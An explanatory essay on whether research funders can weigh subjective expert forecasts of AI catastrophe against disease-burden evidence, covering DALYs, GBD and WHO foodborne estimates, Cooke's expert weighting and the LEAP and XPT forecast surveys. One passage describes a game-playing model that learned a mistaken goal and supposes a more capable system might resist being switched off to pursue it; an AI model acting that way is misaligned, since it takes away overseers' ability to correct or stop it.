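# Disease-burden evidence and subjective forecasts of AI catastrophe in research funding

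## The question and the two arguments

Burden of disease is an estimate of the health that a population loses to a cause in a given period. Governments, charities and research agencies use it to compare very different conditions, such as depression, which kills few people but disables many, and lung cancer, which does nearly all its harm through early death. The estimates draw on data about harm that has already happened. Advocates of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research ask funders to spend money on preventing a catastrophe caused by AI. No such catastrophe has ever happened, and the probability they cite comes from expert judgement. The dispute is about whether a health or science funder can legitimately let such a probability influence its priorities.

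### Burden, frequencies and judgements

The usual unit of disease burden is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Analysts calculate DALYs by adding years of life lost to years lived with disability. Years of life lost are the years between the age at death and a reference life expectancy. Years lived with disability are years of illness multiplied by a weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose a disease strikes two people in a town. One dies at 60 when the reference life expectancy is 85, and so loses 25 years. The other lives for ten years with symptoms weighted at 0.3, and loses 10 × 0.3 = 3 years. The town's burden from the disease is 25 + 3 = 28 DALYs.

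Diseases can rank differently depending on the unit used to measure their burden. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) used North American figures for 2004 in which lung cancer accounts for 181,000 deaths and depression for about 1,000. In disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), lung cancer accounts for 1.4 million and depression for 4.6 million. Such figures involve more modelling than the arithmetic suggests, but they start from death certificates and surveys of illness.

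Forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on a different kind of probability from disease-burden evidence. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) distinguish frequencies from subjective probabilities. A frequency is how often something has happened in a run of past cases. If 4 in every 100 drivers in a city crashed last year, an insurer can put a similar driver's risk at 4%. A subjective probability is a number for how likely a person judges an event to be, whether or not any frequency supports it. Someone who gives a 4% chance of war between two countries that have never fought is stating a subjective probability. Beard and colleagues add that anyone who states one has to give reasons, so that others can challenge or update it. They also observe that frequencies are more common in public health, while subjective probabilities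 dominate the study of threats to humanity as a whole, which is roughly why researchers in the two fields misunderstand each other.

An AI catastrophe here means an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds a time limit: the deaths must happen within five years, and the 10% refers to the population when those five years began. Extinction would be a much worse outcome. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe a model that learned to play a video game in which the player wins by collecting a coin. During training, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the model still headed right. This is harmless in a game,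 but the worry is that a far more capable system with a similarly slight error in its goal might learn that it is less likely to reach that goal if it lets people switch it off.

### How burden enters funding

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and researchers have compared its spending with disease burden several times. In the mid-1990s, Congress and the public complained that NIH's spending on particular diseases did not match the harm they caused. Gross, Anderson and Powe compared the 1996 spending on 29 conditions with several measures of burden. DALYs predicted funding best, but explained only 39% of the variation between conditions. (0% would mean that knowing the DALYs didn't help predict funding, and 100% that it was enough to predict funding exactly.) Gillum and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2006 and got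 33%.

Funding also rose much less than proportionally with disease burden. In the 2006 data, a condition with twice the DALYs of another received on average 37% more money, rather than twice as much. AIDS received $2.9 billion for 583,000 DALYs, or nearly $5,000 per DALY, while depression received $335 million for 4.6 million DALYs, or about $73 per DALY. These ratios are rough because NIH at the time could count one grant under several conditions, but accounting differences could not explain a gap this large.

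Later studies disagree, mostly because they transform the data differently. Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, found that DALYs explained 31% of the variation across 38 disease categories in 2017, close to the older results. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations*, looked at 27 conditions in 13 years between the mid-1990s and 2019 and found much less, an average of 13% without HIV/AIDS and almost nothing with it. The two earlier teams had taken logarithms of funding and burden, which reduces the influence of extreme values. Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentage shares, so one richly funded disease with a small burden can outweigh the other 26. Their method gives no more than 23% for any year, including the years for which the older studies reported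 39% and 33%, so the published figures do not form a single declining series. Carter and Gevorkian do point to one real change, a large, politically driven increase in Alzheimer's funding from 2016, which weakened the match between funding and burden because the relative burden of dementia had stayed the same.

They regard the poor match as inefficiency, which assumes that money ought to follow burden. Philosophers dispute that assumption. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, examines the view, associated with the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that a disease causing 10% of all suffering from disease should get 10% of the research budget. Kitcher's own version sets aside tractability, meaning whether research on the disease can make progress, which a real funder can hardly do. Wang also objects that totals don't show how badly off each sufferer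 is. Back and neck pain made up 3.37% of the world's DALYs in 2019, and malaria and tuberculosis together made up 3.8%, so under the principle the two pairs would get almost equal research funding.

NIH does not claim to follow any such rule. Under its plan for 2016 to 2020, NIH was to treat disease burden as an "important, but not sole factor". In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress told the agency's director to consider several factors when drawing up each strategic plan: disease burden, the potential return on investment, rare diseases, the determinants of health behind health disparities, and any other factor the director thinks appropriate.

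The current strategy is no closer to a formula. *Advancing NIH's Mission Through a Unified Strategy*, a statement by NIH's director (Bhattacharya, 2025) that the agency updated in July 2026, undertakes to "address urgent health needs". Its priorities include nutrition, autism, HIV, replication studies, alternatives to animal testing and AI as a tool for medicine, but it does not use the word "burden". In November 2025, NIH (2025) announced that its institutes would stop relying on paylines, the cut-off scores from peer review that about half of them had used, and would weigh reviews alongside health priorities, scientific opportunity, the workforce, available funds and the wider portfolio. NIH (2026) repeated much the same list in August 2026.

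Disease burden is thus one criterion among several, and officials weigh them by judgement, without a formula. This matters for the dispute over AI because a forecast of catastrophe would not have to fit into a formula to be considered. But funders also have no established way to include such a forecast, and much depends on what they would do with it.

### Four ways to admit a forecast

The most ambitious way to use the forecast is to enter it in the same table as disease burden. The funder multiplies the probability of the catastrophe by the life-years that would be lost, and compares the product with the DALYs for asthma or stroke. For example, if an event that would kill a tenth of 340 million Americans had an invented probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected toll would be 34 million ÷ 10,000 = 3,400 deaths a year. At 40 lost years each, that makes 136,000 DALYs, slightly more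 than multiple sclerosis in the table of 29 conditions that Gillum and colleagues used. The ranking depends almost entirely on the probability. At 1 in 1,000, AI catastrophe would rank about level with dementia, and at 1 in 100,000 it would rank next to tuberculosis, at the bottom of the table.

A funder could instead set aside a fixed sum for harms with no historical record. AI catastrophe would then compete for money with risks such as engineered pandemics rather than with diseases such as asthma, and the funder would not have to add expected deaths to recorded ones. Someone would still have to decide how large the sum should be, which seems hard to do without at least a rough comparison with everything else.

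The forecast might instead serve only as a reason to fund research. It would help to show that a subject deserves study, whether that is how AI systems acquire unintended goals or how good the forecasts are. Funders would not use it to set the budget, and reviewers would choose among proposals on scientific merit, as they do for any other topic.

The most modest use of a forecast is as a qualitative warning. The funder ignores the number and notes only that some informed people consider the danger serious, which might be enough to justify keeping watch or asking for advice. A funder could consistently accept this use and reject the shared table, so an argument that defeats one use of a forecast may not defeat the others.

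### The argument for exclusion

The case for keeping forecasts of AI catastrophe out of priority-setting has four premises:

- E1: Burden figures rest on observed deaths and illness.
- E2: Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such footing, and nobody can check them.
- E3: Evidence that weak or ambiguous should get no weight.
- E4: A public funder must be able to justify its choices to those who lose by them.

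Together, E1 and E2 imply that disease-burden estimates and subjective forecasts of AI catastrophe differ in kind. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of E2 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past cases, a trusted theory or personal judgement. An estimate from past cases requires a reference class, a set of sufficiently similar earlier events, and they think extinction by AI has none. They also think it has no theory like those that astronomers and physicists use to estimate the danger from asteroids. The forecaster is left with judgement and might defend it with a good track record, but in their view success in predicting elections is weak evidence of accuracy about an event so unlike an election.

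E3 turns this difference into a rule that a funder should set a probability estimate aside entirely, rather than just discount it, when the evidence for it is too weak or too ambiguous. Evidence is weak when there is little of it or it bears only loosely on the question. It is ambiguous when it leaves open which probability is right, so that 0.1% and 10% both look defensible. A bet on a fair coin is uncertain but not ambiguous, because the probability of heads is known to be one half.

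E4 also concerns whether funding decisions can be justified to the people who lose out, which is a separate question from accuracy. Money spent on alignment research is unavailable to other fields, and those who lose funding as a result, such as patients with a disease whose research budget shrinks, can ask why. They can inspect data on how many people have the disease, but they may not be able to inspect an expert panel's feeling that the chance of AI catastrophe is about 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that justification is central to legitimate government, and that a disputed belief is not a good enough reason for a government to restrict what people may do if some of them reasonably disagree with it.

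Their target is narrower than the conclusion of the exclusion argument, though: they are concerned with governments that restrict AI development, for example by limiting the open release of models. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also think governments should act, and favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They object more to numerical forecasts than to plain warnings, and praise the bluntness of a public statement on AI risk whose substance they reject. E3 and E4 must justify extending their case from restrictions on liberty to the division of a research budget.

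### The argument for inclusion

The opposing case also has four premises:

- I1: Funders exist to reduce future harm, which past burden only helps to predict.
- I2: A possible harm counts in proportion to its probability.
- I3: Refusing to use a number treats the probability as zero.
- I4: Informed forecasts put the probability well above zero.

I1 starts from the fact that research money spent today cannot help anyone who died last year. Data on last year's diabetes deaths are useful to a funder because next year's deaths will probably be similar. Where there is no such record, the aim is still to help people in the future, so a funder should look for other evidence about what will happen. Shulman and Thornley apply this reasoning to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. None has ever occurred, so there is no long-run frequency to use. They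 draw on near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical extrapolation from smaller events, and trends such as the growth of AI capabilities, but they rely mainly on estimates that others have published. They admit that the estimates for AI are the most speculative.

I2 is the ordinary rule of expected value. If an outcome has value U and a 10% chance of happening, a decision-maker counts it as 0.1 × U. Governments already apply the rule in cost-benefit analysis, and Shulman and Thornley use it in this standard form, counting only people alive today. From published estimates, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang term for a person's probability of AI doom, models a benevolent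 planner deciding how much to spend on avoiding extinction. Even with probabilities of about 1%, at the bottom of the range among AI experts, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. Supporters of I2 think results like this show how badly the world underinvests, but Narayanan and Kapoor take them as a reason to distrust the whole procedure.

I3 is aimed at funders who would rather not say how likely an AI catastrophe is. They still have to divide a budget. Even if they sincerely have no view, leaving AI catastrophe out of the calculation sends the money exactly where it would go if they were certain that no such catastrophe could occur.

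I4 gives the probability of an AI catastrophe, or at least a lower bound on it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports probabilities of catastrophic outcomes above 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 AI risks, but its threshold for "catastrophic" is far lower than the first survey's and can be met by a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The inclusion argument does not need exact figures. As Shulman and Thornley remark of catastrophic risks in general, it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value.

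A person could consistently accept much of both lists. They could believe that burden figures rest on records, that forecasts of AI catastrophe do not, and that a funder's job is nonetheless to reduce future harm. The direct conflict is between E3 and I3. According to E3, evidence this poor should get no weight, but according to I3, giving it no weight already means picking a probability, and an extremely confident one. E4 and I2 conflict less directly, because the grant that saves the most lives in expectation might still be one that a funder cannot explain to the patients who went without.

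## How much of a disease-burden figure is observed

Premise E1, that burden figures rest on observed deaths and illness, is true of some parts of a typical figure and false of others. The best-known figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), run by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The current edition, GBD 2023, estimates deaths from 292 causes in 204 countries and territories. Some of those countries do not register most of their deaths, so researchers have to estimate both how many people died there and what killed them.

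### From one death to a global estimate

*WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national disease burden* (Jakobsen, Agudo et al., 2026) reports that ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the heart, caused more DALYs in 2023 than any other disease. Suppose a man of 70 dies of a heart attack in a country with good records. A doctor lists on the death certificate the chain of conditions that led to his death, and the condition that started the chain becomes the official cause. The death is observed, but its cause is the doctor's judgement, often made without an autopsy. If the man dies in a village where deaths aren't registered, an interviewer may visit his family months later and ask whether he had chest pain or shortness of breath and how suddenly he died. A doctor or a computer program then picks the most likely cause. This method, called verbal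 autopsy, is good at identifying road accidents but much worse at telling heart attacks from other sudden deaths in old age.

Many death certificates give a cause too vague to use, such as heart failure, cardiac arrest or old age. Heart failure describes how the person died but not which disease led to it. GBD researchers reassign these deaths to specific diseases. For some cause codes they use regressions, or certificates that list several conditions, and for others they use fixed shares drawn from published studies or expert opinion. For example, a country might register 1,500 deaths from ischaemic heart disease and 600 from heart failure. If the researchers reassign half of the 600 to ischaemic heart disease, the total for that disease rises to 1,800, a fifth more than doctors recorded.

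GBD researchers then estimate deaths for the places and years without usable data. For most causes, they fit many models that relate deaths to factors such as smoking, blood pressure and income, and that also use data from neighbouring countries and years. They hold back part of the data, check how well each model predicts it, and give the most accurate models the most weight. Finally, they scale the results so that deaths from all causes add up to the country's total, which is itself an estimate where death registration is incomplete.

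Critics of an earlier edition, GBD 2010, objected that it had cause-of-death data for only about 30% of the world's deaths. The researchers have since added many sources, so that figure is out of date. But the data are still scarcest in some of the poorest countries, where people die youngest and a funder might most want to know the causes of death.

Deaths account for about 90% of the burden of ischaemic heart disease. The rest is illness, such as years lived with chest pain, which researchers measure using disability weights derived from surveys. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and say which is healthier. The more often respondents disagree about a pair, the closer the two conditions' weights are. Other questions ask respondents to compare a programme that prevents deaths with one that prevents a larger number of non-fatal illnesses,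 and researchers use the answers to place death on the same scale. More than 60,000 people have taken part in these surveys.

The resulting weights summarise how bad people think different conditions are, so better medical records would not correct a weight that looks strange. Jakobsen and colleagues use 0.569 for the most advanced stage of kidney disease, 0.200 for profound intellectual disability and 0.015 for living with a peanut allergy. Someone who thinks 0.200 is far too low for a profound disability disagrees with that judgement rather than with any fact about patients.

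The researchers express their uncertainty by repeating the calculation hundreds of times, drawing the inputs at random from their plausible ranges each time. They then report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This interval reflects only the uncertainty they built into the calculation, so it doesn't account for any cause of death they left out. The estimates of foodborne disease show how much such an omission can matter.

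### Which foodborne deaths depend on expert judgement

A laboratory can find *Salmonella* in a patient, but usually nobody knows whether it came from chicken, water, a pet or another person. To calculate how much disease food causes, the World Health Organization (WHO) therefore has to estimate the share that came from food. Its first global estimates, published in 2015, covered 31 hazards and put the toll for 2010 at 420,000 deaths and 33 million DALYs. The second edition, *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden* (Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2026), covers 42 hazards and estimates that contaminated food caused 1.52 million deaths (95% interval 0.783 to 2.51 million) and 57.1 million DALYs in 2021. The DALY total is close to WHO's figures for malaria (52 million) and tuberculosis (60 million).

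Some of the inputs are themselves GBD estimates. For diarrhoea outside the richest countries, the team started from GBD's modelled number of cases and WHO's own estimate of deaths, worked out how much of each was due to each microbe, and then multiplied by the share that came from food. Across all 42 hazards, this last step reduced the estimate from 2.56 billion illnesses by all routes to 866 million from food, about a third of the total.

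The food share came from different places for different hazards. Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues (2026), in *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways*, describe which ones went to panels of experts. Combining their list with the death estimates of Lake and colleagues gives this rough breakdown:

| How the team set the food share | Hazards | Deaths in 2021 |
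|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | Lead; the 14 microbes that cause diarrhoea, including *Salmonella* and norovirus; typhoid, hepatitis A and several other infections | about 840,000 |
| Data on exposure through food | Inorganic arsenic, aflatoxins, cadmium, dioxin, methylmercury | about 654,000 |
| Assumed to be entirely foodborne | *Listeria*, botulism, pork tapeworm, several flukes, peanut allergy, cassava cyanide and others | about 30,000 |
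| Earlier studies, replacing the experts' answers | Two parasites, *Toxoplasma gondii* and *Echinococcus multilocularis* | under 1,000 |

So a little over half of the deaths depend on experts' estimates of a percentage. Most of the others are attributed to arsenic, and nobody observed those directly either, because doctors can't tell a heart attack caused by arsenic in rice from one that would have happened anyway. The team took each country's arsenic intake from published studies and applied a model of how the lifetime risk of heart disease rises with intake. They used this to estimate the fraction of heart disease deaths that would not have occurred without the arsenic. If that fraction is 5% in a country with 100,000 such deaths, 5,000 of them are attributed to arsenic. Worldwide, the team attributed 530,000 deaths from ischaemic heart disease to arsenic in food.

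The estimate for lead combines both methods. GBD supplies the total number of deaths from lead, and the experts estimate the share of exposure that comes from food at 46–59% in South-East Asia and 7–30% elsewhere. The result is 466,000 deaths from lead in food, with an interval from −52,300 to 1.18 million. Lake and colleagues explain that the negative bound comes from GBD's estimate for lead. The evidence behind that estimate, which GBD grades separately with star ratings, is consistent with lead causing no deaths from heart disease or stroke.

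The team's choice of which effects to count changed the estimate much more than any of these intervals suggest. Earlier researchers had estimated that four metals in food, including arsenic and lead, caused 56,000 deaths. The new figure for the same four metals is 1.11 million, about twenty times as many, mainly because it includes deaths from heart disease and stroke. An interval around the old figure could hardly have reflected this difference, because the old calculation left out those deaths.

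### How Cooke's Classical Model tests experts

WHO estimated the food share using structured expert judgement, a formal procedure for eliciting, testing and combining experts' probabilities. It chose Cooke's Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991. In this model, every expert also answers some questions with known answers, called seed questions, and those who answer them well get more weight.

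*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes the first round. One seed question asked what proportion of its vegetables the world's most import-dependent region imported in 2010. Another, for the panel on lead, asked for the average concentration of lead in Americans' blood in a 2007–2008 survey. The experts could not look anything up, and nobody expected them to know the exact figures. For each question, they gave a median, a value they thought the truth had only a 5% chance of falling below, and a value they thought it had only a 5% chance of exceeding.

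These three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert's probabilities are right, the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low value and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the high value 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. Write these expected shares as *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and write *s* for the shares that the expert actually gets over *N* questions. The mismatch between them is

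I(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

which is zero when the shares match exactly. For an expert whose probabilities are right, 2*N* × I(*s*, *p*) roughly follows a known distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The score for statistical accuracy is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose two experts answer 13 seed questions. For the first, the truth falls in the four ranges 1, 6, 5 and 1 times, and the score is about 0.93. The second is overconfident, with ranges that are too narrow. The counts are 4, 3, 2 and 4, so the truth is outside the stated range 8 times, and the score is about 0.0001. The usual pass mark of 0.05 is fairly lenient. An expert should expect to miss only one or two of the 13, but can miss five and still pass if the misses and hits are spread evenly around the medians.

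An expert could also score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method includes a second score, called informativeness, which measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with a spread-out background distribution. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the expert's ranges.

Each expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by informativeness. Accuracy has the larger effect because it can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while informativeness rarely differs by more than a few times. If the overconfident expert in the example is twice as informative as the other, the products are 0.0002 and 0.93, so the overconfident expert gets almost no weight. Analysts can also set a cut-off below which experts get no weight, choosing the one that gives the combined answer the best score. They then apply the weights to the questions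 with unknown answers, such as the percentage of typhoid cases that come from food.

### How the experts did

Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* that only 4 of the 72 experts in the first round (6%) reached the 5% pass mark, compared with 29% in other studies that used the method. WHO had conducted the interviews remotely, in several languages, with interviewers and experts who were new to the procedure. Yet when the analysts weighted and combined the experts' estimates within each panel, all but one of the 112 distinct panels passed.

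Overconfident experts tend to give narrow ranges in different places, so averaging them produces a wider range that is more likely to contain the truth. A plain average with equal weights also passed the accuracy test, but its informativeness was only 0.51, compared with 1.56 for the typical individual expert. Performance weights raised informativeness to 1.14 but were slightly less accurate. Performance weighting therefore mostly gave WHO narrower ranges that were still about right.

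The analysts tested the combined answers on the same seed questions they used to set the weights, which overstates the answers' accuracy. Holding some questions back for a separate test was impractical with so many overlapping panels. Performance weights also beat equal weights in only 69% of the panels, compared with 97% in a set of earlier studies.

WHO tried to improve on the first round in the second. It screened experts for qualifications, experience and publications, and gave them access to training videos and practice questions. Pires and colleagues used 1,463 assessments from 146 experts. The technical report on the exercise, *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026), counts 160 experts because it covers a wider set of hazards. About 11% of the experts' accuracy scores passed, up from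 6% in the first round, and Nane and colleagues credit the training. They also found that experts who gave narrower ranges tended to be less accurate, and that nobody could have identified the few good performers without testing them.

However, the combined answers got worse. Under the weighting method that most often scored best, about 14% of the 505 panels fell below the pass mark. This suggests that the panels were too small, although it is not the failure rate of the final answers, because the team used the best-scoring method for each panel. Panels averaged 13 experts in the first round, but in the second, 150 had only four, the minimum. Only about a third of the combinations of hazard and region had enough experts of their own, and for most of the others the team borrowed opinions from a neighbouring region.

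WHO also checked the experts' answers against other evidence. Its specialists rejected the answers on *Toxoplasma gondii* because they did not fit the parasite's life cycle, and those on *Echinococcus multilocularis* because they contradicted field data. For 25 pathogens, Pires and colleagues could compare the panels' answers with national studies, and the two generally ranked the sources of infection in a similar order. But the experts gave vegetables a fairly small role in infections with one dangerous group of *E. coli* in the richest countries of the Americas, whereas outbreak investigations have found vegetables to be an important source.

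### The parity claim

Supporters of the inclusion argument can reply to E1 that burden figures already contain subjective judgement and health funders use them anyway, so a funder cannot reject forecasts of AI catastrophe just because they are subjective. When WHO released the new estimates, its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said governments could use them to prioritise action. Dropping the expert panels would not have removed the judgement. In *WHO’s Foodborne Disease Estimates Is a Student-Researcher Treasure*, IFSAN, a food safety group at George Washington University, describes structured elicitation as a substitute for the individual judgements that modellers would otherwise make when they lack data.

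A funder's rule that no number based on opinion may influence priorities would exclude estimates of foodborne typhoid as well as forecasts of AI catastrophe, and few people would want to apply it. The parity claim is therefore right that subjectivity alone does not disqualify a number, but it does not show that the two kinds of judgement are equally good.

The main reply is that WHO's experts divide up illness that is known to exist. Millions of people catch typhoid every year, and the experts estimate what share of those cases comes from food. If a panel attributes 40% of cases to food when the true share is 20%, WHO will overstate food's toll by a factor of two, but the extra cases are real and were caused by water or human contact. AI forecasters estimate whether the harm will occur at all. If they say 5% and the right figure is 0.05%, they have overstated the expected deaths by a factor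 of 100, and there may never be any deaths to attribute to another cause.

Lead makes this contrast less clear. Lake and colleagues include 466,000 deaths from lead in their table even though the interval includes zero. They also attribute 13,000 deaths to one type of *E. coli*, with an interval from −21,500 to 53,200. So burden researchers sometimes count a harm in full, at its average estimate, when they are not sure that it exists. They stop when the average is negative. For two other types of *E. coli*, they left out some or all of the burden because they had so little confidence that the bacteria caused it. This practice differs from E3, which would give weak or ambiguous evidence no weight. Still, the doubt about lead is over how to interpret data on people with more or less lead in their bodies, many of whom have already had heart attacks, whereas no such data exist for AI catastrophe.

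The second part of the reply is that WHO tested its experts. The test is limited because its seed questions differed from the ones WHO needed answered. Someone who is good at estimating vegetable imports may be bad at estimating how typhoid spreads. Aspinall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the answers to the real questions until the true values are observed. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI forecasters' success with elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Their complaint applies here in a milder form, because the seed questions came from the experts' own field and often from their own region.

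The test results also complicate the use of WHO as a precedent. Nearly nine in ten scores failed, even though the experts were answering questions in their own field and had been offered training. If food safety specialists are this overconfident about food and disease, a funder has little reason to trust raw probabilities from AI experts, whose calibration is much harder to test. WHO's numbers became usable because the analysts measured the overconfidence and corrected for it. A funder who takes the parity claim seriously should ask for AI forecasts to be tested and corrected in the same way, as far as possible, before relying on them.

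E1 therefore needs to be weaker than it looks. Burden figures combine observed deaths and illness with models and opinion, in proportions that vary by disease and country. Estimates for typhoid and AI catastrophe both involve judgement, but observation constrains that judgement much more for typhoid.

### COVID-19 and the use of past burden

I1 treats past burden only as a guide to future harm, but the burden figures already include some future harm. WHO's method assigns all the later effects of an exposure to the year the exposure began, so the 2021 total includes decades of disability among children whose mothers had recently eaten contaminated fish. This projection covers only harm already under way and adds nothing for a disease that has not yet appeared.

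For ischaemic heart disease, as for diabetes, a funder can use past burden to predict future burden. COVID-19 is harder to predict this way. Nobody had the disease in 2018, so even a perfectly accurate burden table for that year would have shown no burden from it. In 2021 it was among the leading causes of death and, according to the GBD figures that Lake and colleagues cite, it caused more DALYs than anything else, ahead of ischaemic heart disease. By 2023 it had dropped to about twentieth among causes of death. A funder that set its budget in proportion to the latest table would have spent nothing on COVID-19 just before the pandemic and far too much just after its peak.

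Direct counts also missed most of the pandemic's estimated death toll, even after the deaths had happened. Countries reported about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, while WHO estimated that about 14.9 million more people died in those years than would have died without the pandemic. Some of the difference is people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed, but much of it is people who were never tested for the virus or whose deaths were never registered.

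COVID-19 is good evidence for I1, but supporters of exclusion can reasonably answer that the funder's mistake was to use a single year. Pandemics are rare but have happened before, so their average toll over a long period is some evidence about the future. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed roughly 50 million people. Spread over the following century, that is 500,000 deaths a year, not far below the current toll of malaria. A table that included this average would have put pandemics near the top of the infectious diseases, without using anyone's subjective probability of a new coronavirus.

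That average is uncertain because it depends almost entirely on the 1918 pandemic. Without 1918, it falls to about 20,000 deaths a year, from the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which killed roughly a million people each. Including 1918 therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about 25, and whether to include it depends on a judgment about whether it is still a fair guide to a world with antibiotics, intensive care and air travel. Even so, the funder has recorded deaths to use as evidence. The same calculation for AI catastrophe gives zero over any period, and would do so whether the danger was negligible or had not arrived yet.

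## What forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on and whether they can be checked

There are no past deaths from AI catastrophe to average, so anyone who wants a probability has to ask people for one. Supporters of exclusion claim in E2 that the answers are not based on observation and that nobody can check them. Supporters of inclusion claim in I4 that informed people put the probability well above zero.

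### What experts answered in 2026

The most useful recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts. Most of the panel's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a US intelligence research agency's geopolitical forecasting tournament.

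In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, as defined earlier. Panellists answered under two assumptions about the state of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

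| Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A funder who wants a single number also needs the chance of each scenario. If slow progress had a 75% chance and rapid progress 25%, the probability by 2100 would be roughly 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. With the chances reversed, it would be 8%. LEAP asked about such scenarios in 2025, but panellists had to predict what the panel would say in 2030, which is not quite the same as predicting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of the results after readers noticed that it had not clearly distinguished the two, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

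Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% under slow progress. The experts interpreted AI's share differently. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others counted the main non-AI dangers separately.

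Experts on the panel disagree a lot. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in forecasts from the first three surveys to the uncertainty that individual experts expressed and 51% to disagreement between experts. Recruiting more experts would make the median more stable but would not reduce the uncertainty or the disagreement. In written explanations of their catastrophe forecasts, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

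### The 2022 tournament

LEAP's figures for catastrophe are new, and most of the research on how far to trust such figures concerns an older exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Hadshar, in an overview written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses the two group sizes, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which would be impossible if there had been only 80.

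Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and they could win prizes for persuasive written arguments. The organisers could not reward accuracy about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other forecasters will say. This is meant to encourage effort, because forecasters who expect the others to work hard and end up near the truth can best predict them by working hard too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), who proposed the method, tested it on questions with known answers. People they randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than a third group with neither incentive.

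The organisers asked about catastrophe and extinction separately, and defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Hadshar reports these medians for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
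| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The XPT's catastrophe forecasts are the ones to compare with LEAP's. They are four to six times as high as the XPT's extinction forecasts of 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, which people often quote as the estimates of AI risk. The XPT experts' 12% for catastrophe is close to the 10% that LEAP's broader group of experts gave under rapid progress, and the superforecasters' 2.13% is close to LEAP's 2% under slow progress. The match may be a coincidence, since the XPT forecasts do not assume any particular rate of progress.

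The forecasts also vary widely around the medians. A quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of superforecasters gave an answer too low to distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph.

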